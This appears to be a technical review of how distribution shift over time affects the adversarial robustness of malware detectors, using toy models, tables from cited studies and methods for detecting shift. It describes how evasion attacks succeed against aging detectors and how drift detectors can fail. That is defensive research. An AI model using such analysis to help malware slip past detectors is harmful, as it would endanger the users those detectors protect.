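For static features, training on all past years reduced RobustDrop from 0.105 to 0.036 on the emulator and from 0.096 to 0.014 on phones. However, attack success rose from 0.222 to 0.256 on the emulator and from 0.182 to 0.236 on phones. The study's text says that this kind of retraining reduces attack success, but its table contradicts that claim for both static and dynamic features.

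On phones, RobustDrop improved mostly because the baseline fell. The baseline, roughly estimated by adding RobustDrop to robust accuracy, was 0.692 for models trained on one year and 0.629 for models trained on all past years. That is a fall of 0.063, while robust accuracy on later apps rose by only 0.019. An operator who looked only at RobustDrop would think that retraining had almost solved the problem. On the emulator, the improvement looks more real, because robust accuracy rose by 0.065 and the baseline hardly changed.

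With dynamic features, retraining did not help. Clean accuracy on the emulator was 0.743 for models trained on one year and 0.605 for models trained on all past years, which had roughly ten times as much data. The study suggests that old apps dilute what a model learns about recent ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on only the latest three years also did worse than models trained on one year.

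The rows may not be comparable. The sample of past years should be no bigger than a single year's training set. On phones both have 3,747 apps, but on the emulator the sample has 3,668 and the single year has 2,220, which suggests that the two rows cover different years.

### Other reasons for caution

The share of malware in KronoDroid varies from year to year, and the study measures robust accuracy over malware and benign apps together. The score can therefore change only because the class balance does, and it also includes attacks on benign apps.

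The second attack, SPSA, provides almost no further evidence about robustness. When the script moved features back to permitted values, it removed every SPSA edit to static features and 97% of the edits to dynamic features on the emulator. SPSA's success rate was zero throughout. The study rightly reports that this is not a sign of robustness and relies on FGSM for its main results. Robust accuracy under SPSA still fell over time, much as it did under FGSM. The detector was losing ordinary accuracy, which can look like a loss of robustness even when the attack changes nothing.

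Nobody built the altered apps, and malware that loses a permission it needs may stop working. Real malware may therefore evade these detectors at a different rate from the one reported.

The study also measured shift only by date, not by type. It says that its data combine changes in $P(x)$ with changes in $P(y \mid x)$, which is plausible over thirteen years, but it does not test for either. *TIF* (2025), which trains Android detectors to cope with changes over time, acknowledges the same limitation. It uses the split by date as a stand-in for the effects of malware evolution, and says that this does not separate new programming interfaces from new malware families or changes in app markets.

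### Attacks that succeed more often on later malware

McFadden and colleagues avoid several of these problems, because they attack only malware that all seven of their detectors catch and add only code from real apps. They also repeat each experiment with ten random seeds. The four other attacks they tested became more successful over time, just as their own did:

| Attack | Training year | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
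|---|---|---|---|---|
| McFadden and colleagues' own | 70.0% | 78.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| APG | 53.4% | 65.0% | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| AdvDroidZero | 49.7% | 61.0% | 77.5% | 86.8% |
| EvadeDroid | 43.8% | 56.4% | 75.7% | 86.8% |
| Random changes | 46.2% | 58.9% | 77.1% | 87.6% |

The last row is the most telling, because its attacker picks pieces of benign code at random. The method is the same in every column, but its success rate rises from below half to seven in eight. The main attack did worst in the training year, even though the attacker had the advantage of having practised on the same malware in half of the settings. The figures for three years come only from detectors trained on 2021 data, so the final step, unlike the first two, mixes the effect of time with the choice of training year.

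Detectors trained on 2021 data missed an average of 35.6% of that year's malware, 63.8% of the malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. The test uses only the malicious apps that all seven detectors caught, so its rising rate may partly reflect which apps are left.

The loss of accuracy also limits how much the rise in attack success matters to an operator. By the third year, the detector misses 95% of malware with no alteration, so even if every attack succeeded, an attacker could hide only the remaining 5%. Nearly all the harm by then comes from lost accuracy, although attack success grew a great deal in these experiments. Added vulnerability matters most in the first year or two, or for a detector that its operators keep up to date.

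McFadden and colleagues also tested retraining the detector each month on 400 newly labelled apps that it had been unsure about. Average F1 over three years rose from 0.27 to 0.50, but an attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts still succeeded 88.5% of the time, down from 93.9%. Updating could even undo earlier protection. Against detectors hardened by training on altered malware, the same attacker's success rate rose from 0.4% to 20.6% after monthly updates with ordinary apps.

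A Windows malware detector designed for changing data shows a similar gap between accuracy and robustness. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tests a system that repeatedly aligns its representations of old, labelled malware with those of a small number of newer labelled samples. Over five monthly windows, an attacker who had full access to the model and could alter its input features directly succeeded every time. An attacker who had to modify working programs, and could only query the detector for a score, succeeded 13% of the time. The results show that adapting to new malware does not by itself prevent these attacks, but the experiment has no comparison with a detector that was not updated, so it cannot show whether adapting made the system more or less robust.

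### Intrusions, tweets and photographs

Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, studied attackers who alter their network traffic without access to the intrusion detector or knowledge of its state, including whether it is failing. They used traffic from a real organisation with more than 300 machines and changed the malicious packets themselves, so that the attacks remained physically possible. They tested 48 detectors in two case studies, one over 8 days and one over 4 years. The alterations lowered the detection rate overall, but some backfired.

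This is less surprising given how robust accuracy is calculated. Altering malicious traffic can help the attacker only if the detector would have caught the original, and can hurt only if the detector would have missed it. An aging detector misses more malicious traffic, so an attacker who blindly alters everything has less to gain and more to lose. Apruzzese and colleagues present their work as exploratory, and it is best read as a warning against assuming that attacks always add to the damage from drift.

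For text, the evidence is about changes of dataset and not about time. Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, took three language models that classify tweets and attacked them by swapping important words for similar ones. They then retrained the models on altered tweets from a dataset about irony and attacked them again, on that dataset and on two others. These are the accuracies under attack of BERT, the best of the three after retraining:

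| Dataset | Before retraining | After retraining on altered irony tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 12.67% | 78.35% |
| Hate speech | 13.36% | 21.67% |
| Offensive language | 7.98% | 16.65% |

Retraining added 66 points on irony and fewer than 9 on each of the other datasets. Omar and Mohaisen attribute this difference to distribution shift and expect the same to happen to deployed models over time. But detecting irony and detecting hate speech are different tasks, and a monitor would not normally switch tasks just by staying in use. The results do show that protection learned on one kind of text may hardly carry over to another. They do not show forgetting, despite the paper's title, because it reports no second attack on the irony tweets after the models had learned from newer data. A companion study of sentiment analysis, *Quantifying the Performance of Adversarial Training on Language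 Models with Distribution Shifts* (2022), found that older network designs were more susceptible to distribution shift than BERT.

The best-controlled evidence comes from images. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 image classifiers, all trained to resist attacks, on their usual test photos and on shifted ones. Some shifted photos came from other collections with the same classes, and others had added fog, blur, noise or similar damage. The attack and the limit on how much it could change each photo stayed the same. Accuracy under attack fell by 18 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack.

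Li and colleagues list clean and robust accuracy for twenty models that sort small photos into ten classes, which is enough to split the fall. Here are the model that was most robust on the usual photos and the one that was least robust:

| | Most robust model | Least robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, usual to shifted photos | 93.2% to 76.0% | 83.3% to 64.9% |
| Robust accuracy | 70.7% to 44.4% | 43.3% to 25.3% |
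| Attack success, calculated from these | 24% to 42% | 48% to 61% |
| Fall due to lost accuracy | 13.0 points | 9.6 points |
| Fall due to added vulnerability | 13.3 points | 8.4 points |

In both models, added vulnerability accounts for about half of the fall. So a shift in the data can make a classifier easier to attack, even on inputs it still classifies correctly and with no change in the attacker. Malware detectors may or may not lose robustness in the same proportion, since five years of software development changes the data very differently from fog on a photograph.

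Li and colleagues also conclude that the most robust models lose the most robustness under shift. This is true in percentage points, as the table shows, but the stronger model lost a smaller share of its robust accuracy (37%) than the weaker one did (42%).

The results for noise address more directly whether the type of shift can explain a fall in robust accuracy. Adding random noise to the photos lowered the models' robust accuracy by about 9 points on average, but by 46 points for one training method. The photos and the noise were the same in both cases, so an engineer could not have predicted from a correct description of the shift which fall to expect.

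## What each kind of shift predicts for robustness

The type of shift may rule out some outcomes even if it does not determine how much robustness a classifier loses. We can find out which ones by keeping the classifier and the attack fixed, changing only the data, and calculating the change in robustness.

Suppose again that the app store's detector reduces each app to one number x and flags the app if x is above 0. For benign apps, x follows N(−2, 1), the normal distribution with mean −2 and variance 1, and for malicious apps it follows N(2, 1). An attacker can lower the x of a malicious app by up to 1, and nobody attacks benign apps.

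Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The detector catches a malicious app if x is above 0, which has probability Φ(2) = 0.977. Under attack it catches only those that started above 1, which has probability Φ(1) = 0.841. Attack success is therefore 1 − 0.841/0.977, or 14%. If malicious apps have mean μ, the threshold is t and the budget is ε, then for malware alone

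$$A = \Phi(\mu - t), \qquad R = \Phi(\mu - t - \epsilon), \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\Phi(\mu - t - \epsilon)}{\Phi(\mu - t)}$$

### Prior shift

Malware's share of the store does not appear in these formulas. It matters only when we pool the two classes. If a share π of all apps is malicious, overall robust accuracy is

$$0.841\,\pi + 0.977\,(1 - \pi)$$

This comes to 0.909 when half of all apps are malicious and 0.869 when 80% are. In both cases, clean accuracy is 0.977 and any given malicious app is equally easy to hide.

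The same holds for any classifier and any attack. Detection, robust detection and attack success for malware are all averages over $P(x \mid y)$, and prior shift leaves $P(x \mid y)$ alone. So if attack success against malware has risen and the detector hasn't changed, prior shift cannot be the whole explanation. (An operator who raises the threshold because malware has become rarer does make evasion easier, but that changes the detector.)

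This conclusion depends on how finely the labels divide the apps. Suppose malware consists of two families, one following N(3, 1) and the other N(1, 1). If nine in ten malicious apps belong to the family further from the boundary, attack success is 5%. If the families are equally common, it is 20%. When each family has its own label, this change in the mix is a pure prior shift, and attack success within each family stays the same. When the only labels are "malicious" and "benign", the same change is a concept shift, because it alters the distribution of inputs within the malicious class. An engineer who sees attack success rise should therefore check the mix of families before concluding that malware itself has changed.

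### Covariate shift

For covariate shift, let f be the classifier, and let attackers now alter inputs of either class. Define the pointwise robust risk r(x) as the probability that the classifier gets an input at x wrong, either unaltered or after some change δ within the budget:

$$r(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x + \delta) \neq y]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Covariate shift changes nothing in this expression, because f and ε are fixed and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. It changes only how often each x occurs. The robust risk in use, which is 1 minus robust accuracy, is the average of r(x) over the test inputs, and multiplying and dividing by $P_{tr}(x)$ turns it into an average over the training inputs:

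$$1 - R_{tst} = \int P_{tst}(x)\, r(x)\, dx = \int P_{tr}(x)\, w(x)\, r(x)\, dx, \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{tst}(x)}{P_{tr}(x)}$$

The ratio w(x) is called the importance weight. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use it to estimate ordinary error under covariate shift, and *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) notes that the identity holds for any loss function. The identity also holds for robust risk because, once we fix the classifier and the attack, the worst-case loss is a number for each input-label pair.

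The formula needs the support condition that $P_{tr}(x)$ is above zero wherever $P_{tst}(x)$ is. If new apps use an interface that did not exist in the training year, no reweighting of old apps can show how robust the detector is on the new ones. The condition applies only to the original inputs. The altered input x + δ may lie where no app has ever been, since the classifier still produces an output there. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also state a "support condition", but theirs is the reverse, because they ask when training data could be a biased sample of the test data.

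Their example of covariate shift, in which clusters move from ±2 to ±1, shows how large the effect can be. Each cluster has variance 0.5. In both periods, label 1 is more likely exactly when x is above 0, so the best boundary stays at 0. An attack with a budget of 0.5 can change the prediction for any input within 0.5 of that boundary.

| | Clusters at ±2 | Clusters at ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs whose prediction the attack can change | 1.7% | 22% |
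| Clean accuracy | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| Robust accuracy | 98% | 77% |

The flip rate rises thirteenfold even though the boundary is still in the best place. Clean accuracy also falls, because more inputs now lie where the label is uncertain. A model trained on the new data would learn the same boundary and do no better, so under the earlier split the whole fall comes from harder data. Moving the clusters from ±1 to ±2 would also have been covariate shift, but it would have improved robustness by the same amount.

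The importance weights here are about 0.4 at x = 2, 2.8 at x = 1 and 20 at the boundary. Only about 17 of 1,000 training inputs lie within 0.5 of the boundary, and an estimate of the new flip rate from old data depends entirely on them, with an average weight of about 13. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2017) explains that the known guarantees for importance weighting require a finite average squared weight, and that without it a few heavily weighted points can dominate the result. This example meets that condition, but 17 inputs are still very few.

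Covariate shift cannot move the best possible boundary, because that boundary depends only on $P(y \mid x)$. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a second example of covariate shift in which they draw a best boundary that moves, but if each cluster holds one class, as they say, the example is not covariate shift. One class stays at −1.5 while the other moves from 1.5 to 0.5, so an input at −0.25 goes from probably belonging to the left class to probably belonging to the right one, which means $P(y \mid x)$ has changed.

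A real detector's boundary is rarely the best possible one everywhere, because training places it well where apps were common but somewhat arbitrarily where they were rare. If later apps move into a region that was almost empty, the detector may have small margins there only because it had little training data. In that case, retraining should help.

Input distributions do shift in practice. *McNdroid* compared the features of Android apps from each later year with those from 2013, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For features based on which functions call which, the statistic rose from 0.0006 within 2013 to 0.1405 in 2025. The paper calls this covariate shift, but it measured only $P(x)$, and $P(y \mid x)$ may have changed as well.

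An experiment with images comes closer to isolating the effect of the inputs. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) made small colour photos more saturated by pushing their pixel values towards the extremes. This changed $P(x)$, but people could still recognise the objects. They adversarially trained new models on each version. As saturation increased, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%.

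Ding and colleagues also reduced photos of clothing to outlines. The accuracy of ordinary models fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but the robust accuracy of models trained against attacks rose from 65.3% to 86.6%. So data can become harder to classify while robustness becomes easier to achieve. Because they retrained the models for every version of the data, their results concern how robust a model can become on given data and do not show what happens to an old model that stays in use without retraining.

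### Concept shift when the inputs within a class change

If labels cause inputs, concept shift means that $P(x \mid y)$ changes while the class shares stay the same. The benign apps and the attack stay as they were in each of these cases, and only the malicious apps change:

| Malicious apps | Detected, no attack | Detected under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, as at the start | 0.977 | 0.841 | 14% |
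| Mean 1 | 0.841 | 0.500 | 41% |
| Mean 1, threshold refitted to −0.5 | 0.933 | 0.691 | 26% |
| Mean 3 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 2% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 49% |
| A fifth of them follow N(−2, 1), like benign apps | 0.786 | 0.673 | 14% |

When the mean moves from 2 to 1, robust detection falls by 0.341. By the same split as before, 0.117 of this comes from lost accuracy and 0.224 from added vulnerability. Refitting the threshold halfway between the new class means, the best place if the classes are equally common, lowers attack success only to 26%. So about 15 points of the 27-point rise in attack success come from the old threshold, and about 12 from malicious and benign apps now being more alike. Refitting also raises false alarms from 2.3% to 6.7% of benign apps.

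When the mean moves to 3 instead, the detector becomes more robust. The mean might move this way if malware authors grew careless or found it more profitable to do something conspicuous. This move is as much a concept shift as the move to 1.

The case with the smaller standard deviation should worry an operator most. Malware has moved closer to the boundary but also clusters more tightly, so the detector catches exactly as much of it as before. Attack success rises from 14% to 49%, but a store that tracks only ordinary detection would see no change. In the last row, a new family looks just like benign software. Ordinary detection drops by a fifth, but attacks on the malware that the detector still catches succeed about as often as before.

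All of these results follow from how the margins compare with the budget:

$$s = P(\text{margin} \le \epsilon \mid \text{malicious and caught})$$

Attack success rises when a shift moves detected malicious apps close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across within the perturbation budget, and falls when it moves them beyond that distance. Apps that the shift itself moves across the boundary lower accuracy and are no longer counted in attack success. This could explain why *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* found that attack success rose over time in some configurations but not in others, although the study did not measure the apps' distances from the boundary.

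### Concept shift when only the labels change

If inputs cause labels, concept shift means that $P(y \mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ stays the same. The flip rate then cannot change, because it is an average over the same distribution of inputs, and the true label does not affect whether an attack can alter a prediction. That depends only on the input, the classifier and the budget.

Ding and colleagues use one minus the flip rate, which they call "robustness w.r.t. predictions", to tell whether robust accuracy is low because the model makes mistakes or because attacks can change its predictions. This measure needs no labels, so an app store can compute it on this week's apps without waiting a year for antivirus verdicts to settle.

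Attack success and robust accuracy do depend on labels, and they can change in surprising ways. Starting again from the original distributions, with equally many malicious and benign apps, the store could change its rules in one of two ways. It could start counting everything between −1 and 0, mostly aggressive adware it used to tolerate, as malware. Or it could start tolerating everything between 0 and 1.

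| | Old rules | Adware counts as malware | Apps between 0 and 1 tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all apps that the attack could get past the detector | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Malware detected, no attack | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.974 |
| Malware detected under attack | 0.841 | 0.741 | 0.974 |
| Attack success | 14% | 14% | 0% |

The first change adds malware that the detector has never caught, so robust detection falls only because accuracy falls. The second removes the label "malicious" from exactly the apps that the attack could hide. Attack success drops to zero because hiding those apps no longer counts as a successful attack, although the detector and the apps have not changed.

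The difference between clean and robust accuracy also cannot exceed the flip rate, because an attack can make a correct prediction wrong only by changing it. Whatever rules the store adopts, this attack can lower overall accuracy by at most 7.9 percentage points.

### Correlations that later break

When there are many features, an app's margin also depends on which ones the detector uses, and some of those may be useful only for a while. Researchers call a feature core if it has a bearing on the label, and spurious if it has none but correlates with the label in the training data. For example, the Android version an app was built for is spurious in a dataset where the malware is older than the benign apps.

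A small extension of the model shows why this matters for robustness. Each app now has a core feature and a spurious one. In the training year, each feature independently follows N(2, 1) for malware and N(−2, 1) for benign apps. One detector uses only the core feature. Another weights both features equally, which puts the average malicious app about 2.8 from the boundary instead of 2. An attacker can shift an app's features by a straight-line distance of up to 1. Later, malware authors switch to the current Android version, so malware looks like benign apps in the spurious feature.

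| | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success in the training year | 14% | 3% |
| Attack success after the correlation breaks | 14% | 68% |

The detector that uses both features is much more robust in the training year, and stays so as long as the correlation lasts. Once the correlation breaks down, the detector misses half of all malware even without an attack, and attackers can hide two-thirds of the malware it would otherwise detect.

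Adversarial training, the most popular defence against adversarial examples, may push classifiers towards features of this kind. It attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a linear model that predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. They show that adversarial training minimises

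$$\left(1 - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta + \epsilon \lVert \theta \rVert_q\right)^2$$

Here θ is the weight vector, σ_θ is the typical error without an attack, and ε‖θ‖_q is the most an attacker can change the prediction. Training can lower this total by reducing σ_θ or ‖θ‖_q.

The formula for ‖θ‖_q depends on how the budget limits the attacker. For an ℓ₂ budget, which limits straight-line distance, ‖θ‖_q is the length of the weight vector. Putting a weight of 1 on one core feature gives a length of 1. Splitting that weight into ½ on the core feature and ½ on a spurious feature that nearly always agrees with it gives almost the same predictions but a length of only 0.71, so the attacker can change the prediction less. Training therefore favours using the spurious feature.

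If the budget instead limits the change to each feature separately (an ℓ∞ budget), ‖θ‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 whether or not the model spreads its weights, so spreading them has no benefit. The exception is when a spurious feature has a larger scale than the core ones, because a small weight on it is enough.

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers, ten for each kind of budget. When they added noise, blur and similar damage, which affects objects and backgrounds alike, accuracy remained roughly proportional to accuracy on ordinary photos. On photos of household objects taken in people's homes, where the usual backgrounds are missing, the adversarially trained models lost more accuracy than their lower starting accuracy would explain. These photos also show objects from unusual angles, so the background may not account for all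 of the extra loss.

Their bird test isolates the effect of the background better. In 95% of the training pictures, land birds appeared on land and water birds on water. All ten models trained with ℓ₂ budgets, and six of the ten trained with ℓ∞ budgets, lost more accuracy than an ordinary model when the backgrounds were swapped.

They also trained models on photos with a slight tint that correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate these models were under attack, as long as the test photos had the same tint. Together these results fit the two-feature example well, but Moayeri and colleagues measured accuracy under attack only where the correlation held. Where it broke, they measured only ordinary accuracy, so these experiments don't directly show that attack success rises when the correlation breaks.

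The broader evidence is that resistance to small deliberate changes gives limited protection against natural shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. They point out that a more accurate model usually does better on shifted photos too, so they first fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on shifted photos from accuracy on ordinary ones. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on shifted photos minus this prediction:

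$$\rho = \text{acc}_2 - \beta(\text{acc}_1)$$

They also report relative robustness, which is how much a defence raises the original model's accuracy on shifted photos. A defence is useful only if both numbers are positive.

Effective and relative robustness differed widely for adversarially trained models on video. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on one frame with accuracy on the worst of the surrounding frames, which people can barely tell apart. Effective robustness averaged 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points because adversarial training had made the models less accurate even without the shift. Most defences did not help on other natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several of them, though not in every case.

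This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ by small amounts, comparable to an attack budget, so a larger margin helps. But a new kind of photo or a new generation of apps can differ from earlier ones by far more than any budget used in training.

Wang, Pan and Wang's later paper, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), suggests that the trade-off Moayeri and colleagues found is not universal. In their analysis, it depends mainly on how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label and how well each feature separates the classes. If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature separates the classes better than the core one, training on altered data increases reliance on the spurious feature under both kinds of budget. If the correlation is moderate or the core feature is easier to learn, alterations within an ℓ∞ budget can reduce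 that reliance. They tested this only on artificial data with two features and a linear classifier, and they acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data.

For malware, the evidence is weakly against a trade-off. When McFadden and colleagues trained seven Android detectors against their own attack, average F1 in the first month fell from 0.804 to 0.748, but the average over three years rose from 0.267 to 0.295. The three-year average rose for four detectors and fell for three. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered malware resembled some variants that appeared later. All these scores are on unattacked data, so they show only that adversarial training did not make ordinary accuracy decay faster on average.

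*EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, likewise ranks several detectors with provable resistance to attack among the best over time. The leading ones cut each program into chunks, classify each chunk and take a majority vote. According to the benchmark, they do well because this method gives more influence to the program's header, which changes less over the years than its code. If that is right, these detectors last because they rely on a stable feature, not because they resist attack.

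Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, try to make detectors more robust by reducing the influence of spurious correlations, which is the opposite of what the linear theory seems to favour. The two positions are compatible because the effect of a spurious feature on robustness depends on how hard it is for an attacker to change. An attacker who may alter each pixel only slightly cannot replace a photo's background, so a classifier that uses the background gains some protection until the correlation breaks. A malware author can often add a harmless permission or some benign code easily, so a detector that relies on such features is vulnerable from the first day.

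### What the type settles and what the margin settles

For a fixed classifier, threshold and attack, the derivations give these limits:

| Type of shift | What it cannot change | What it can change | What an engineer needs to predict the new robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | Detection and attack success within each class | Overall robust accuracy | The new class shares |
| Covariate shift | The robust risk r(x) at any given input | How many inputs lie near the boundary, and so every average rate | New inputs without labels, if the old data cover the same region |
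| Concept shift, only labels change | The flip rate | Clean accuracy, robust accuracy, attack success | New labels |
| Concept shift, inputs within a class change | The class shares | Any of the rates | New inputs with labels |
| Mixed shift | Nothing in general | Any of the rates | New inputs with labels |

Prior shift comes closest to what Storkey hoped for. An engineer who knows the new share of malware can calculate the new overall robust accuracy exactly, and it falls if the less robust class has grown. Knowing that a shift is covariate or concept shift isn't enough to predict even whether robustness will rise or fall. Covariate shift can move clusters towards the boundary or away from it, and concept shift can give malware a new mean of 1 or of 3. In each pair, robustness falls in one case and rises in the other, depending on where the inputs end up relative to the boundary.

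Margins are harder to measure in real data than in these examples. Ding and colleagues tried the distance between classes as a substitute and found that it correlated with robustness but did not determine it. Among sets of handwritten digits with the same distance between classes, robustness ranged from 91.3% for digits with smoothed edges to 98.6% for digits in pure black and white. A strong attack run at several budgets gives a more direct estimate, since the smallest budget at which it succeeds against an input is an upper bound on that input's margin. An engineer can compare these estimates for malware caught in two different years to tell whether the malware has moved closer to the boundary, even without knowing what type of shift moved it.

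## Finding out which kind of shift has occurred

New inputs reach a monitor every day, but their labels arrive late and cost money. So it makes sense to start with tests that need no labels, and to know what those tests cannot determine before paying for labels.

### With new inputs but no labels

The simplest way to test whether the inputs have changed is to train a second classifier to tell old apps from new ones. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) call this an auxiliary domain classifier in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. The engineer mixes equal numbers of apps from the training year and the current month, trains the domain classifier on part of the mixture and tests it on the rest. If $P(x)$ has not changed, the domain classifier can do no better than guessing. On 2,000 held-out apps, guessing rarely gets more than 53% right, so a higher score is good evidence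 of a change.

The features that the domain classifier relies on most also show where the data has changed. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under and then applied it to the general population. The domain classifier's most important feature was age, which was correct because the training data had been selected by age.

A high score does not mean that robustness has suffered. Take the previous section's one-number model, with benign apps centred on −2, malicious apps on 2 and the boundary at 0. With equally many apps of each class and a budget of 1, these are the results for three changes in the malicious apps:

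| | As at the start | Mean moves to 1 | Mean moves to 3 | Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy at telling old from new | 50% | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| Share of apps flagged | 50% | 43% | 51% | 50% |
| Share of apps that the attack could get past the detector | 7.9% | 18% | 2.1% | 25% |

The domain classifier performs equally well whether malware moves towards the boundary or away from it. The flip rate (last row) distinguishes the two cases and also needs no labels, so it is worth tracking alongside the classifier. Counting flagged apps is not enough, because in the final column the flip rate has tripled while the share of apps flagged has not changed.

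Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, compare the detector's outputs on old and new data instead of the inputs. An output can be a single number, which is much easier to test than thousands of features. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they removed half the examples of one digit from the older data, and their method detected the change more reliably than a standard test on the images. For a malware detector, comparing scores is better than comparing yes-or-no verdicts, which would miss the change in the final column.

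Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that common drift detectors, which compare two time windows, fail to detect drift in some streams. One example is a stream that repeats with exactly the period of two sliding windows.

### Why unlabelled inputs cannot identify the type

Suppose, as in the first section, that 60% of malicious apps and 5% of benign ones ask for permission to send text messages, and that 6% of all apps are malicious. Then 8.3% of all apps ask for the permission. A few years later, the store finds that 16% do. Prior shift and covariate shift can both explain this exactly:

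| | Training year | Later, under prior shift | Later, under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps that ask for the permission | 8.3% | 16% | 16% |
| Malware's share of all apps | 6% | 20% | 9.1% |
| Chance that an app asking for it is malicious | 43% | 75% | 43% |
| Malicious apps that ask for it | 60% | 60% | 76% |

Under prior shift, 60% of malware and 5% of benign apps still ask for the permission, so malware must make up 20% of all apps for the overall rate of requests to be 16%. Under covariate shift, an app that asks for the permission is still malicious with probability 0.43, and one that does not with probability 0.026, so malware's share is 0.16 × 0.43 + 0.84 × 0.026, or about 9.1%. More unlabelled apps would only confirm the 16%, which is consistent with both kinds of shift.

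*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) states the general result that labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs are not enough to distinguish prior shift from covariate shift. The choice between the two assumptions matters because they tend to give conspicuously different estimates, as *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) points out. It also matters for robustness, because malware is guaranteed to be as easy to hide as before under prior shift but not under covariate shift.

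Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out prior shift, however. Prior shift changes only the proportions of the two classes, so the share of apps asking for the permission must stay between 5% and 60%. A share of 70% would rule it out. Unlabelled inputs can never rule out covariate shift when the old data cover the new inputs, because covariate shift is consistent with any mix of those inputs. Ruling out prior shift still leaves covariate shift, concept shift and mixed shift as possible explanations.

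Tasche suggests using the causal direction to decide which kind of shift has occurred. This works well for diseases and symptoms. For malware, one can argue for either direction, so the method replaces one assumption with another.

The kind of shift a detector finds also depends on which features it uses. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that dropping or merging features preserves prior shift but often does not preserve covariate shift. In its example, 30% of inputs belong to a class that follows N(1.5, 1), and the rest follow N(0, 1). Later the inputs cluster around 2.5, while the probability of each class at any given x stays the same, so the first class makes up about 76% of inputs. Suppose an engineer records only whether x is above 0.75 and assumes that each side of this line keeps its old class mix. The engineer's estimate is too low, at about 56%,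 because inputs above the line now lie much further above it, where the first class is more common.

Because a detector's features leave out some information about each program, a covariate shift among real programs can appear in feature space as a change in the relation between features and labels.

### Estimating malware's share from the flags

An engineer who is willing to assume prior shift can estimate malware's new share without any new labels. Let d be the share of malware that the detector catches and f the share of benign apps that it flags by mistake, both measured on held-out data from the training period. Under prior shift, d and f stay the same. If a share π of apps is now malicious, the detector flags a share m of all apps, where

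$$m = d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{m-f}{d-f}$$

With a 90% detection rate, 5% false alarms and 22% of apps flagged, π is 0.17/0.85, or 20%.

Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of classes. They arrange the detector's past results in a confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of old inputs that had label j and received prediction i. The unknowns are the weights w, the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. If malware used to make up 6% of apps, the same example becomes

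$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.054 & 0.047 \\ 0.006 & 0.893 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{mal}} \\ w_{\text{ben}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.22 \\ 0.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

The solution is $w_{\text{mal}} = 3.33$ and $w_{\text{ben}} = 0.85$, so malware is 3.33 times as common as before, which again gives 20%.

Besides assuming prior shift, the method needs old examples of every class that occurs now and a confusion matrix that has an inverse. With two classes, an inverse exists whenever d and f differ. The method can use a biased or inaccurate detector, but any error in m is divided by d − f, so a poor detector magnifies it. The error becomes about 1.2 times as large when d = 0.90 and f = 0.05, and ten times as large when d = 0.30 and f = 0.20.

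The method fails under evasion because attackers who alter their malware change the inputs within the malicious class. If detection has fallen unnoticed to 45% and the detector still flags 22% of apps, the true share of malware is 0.17/0.40, or 42.5%.

| | What the engineer assumes | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 45% |
| Malware's share of all apps | 20% | 42.5% |
| Malware caught, as a share of all apps | 18% | 19.1% |
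| False alarms, as a share of all apps | 4% | 2.9% |
| Apps flagged | 22% | 22% |
| Malware missed, as a share of all apps | 2% | 23.4% |

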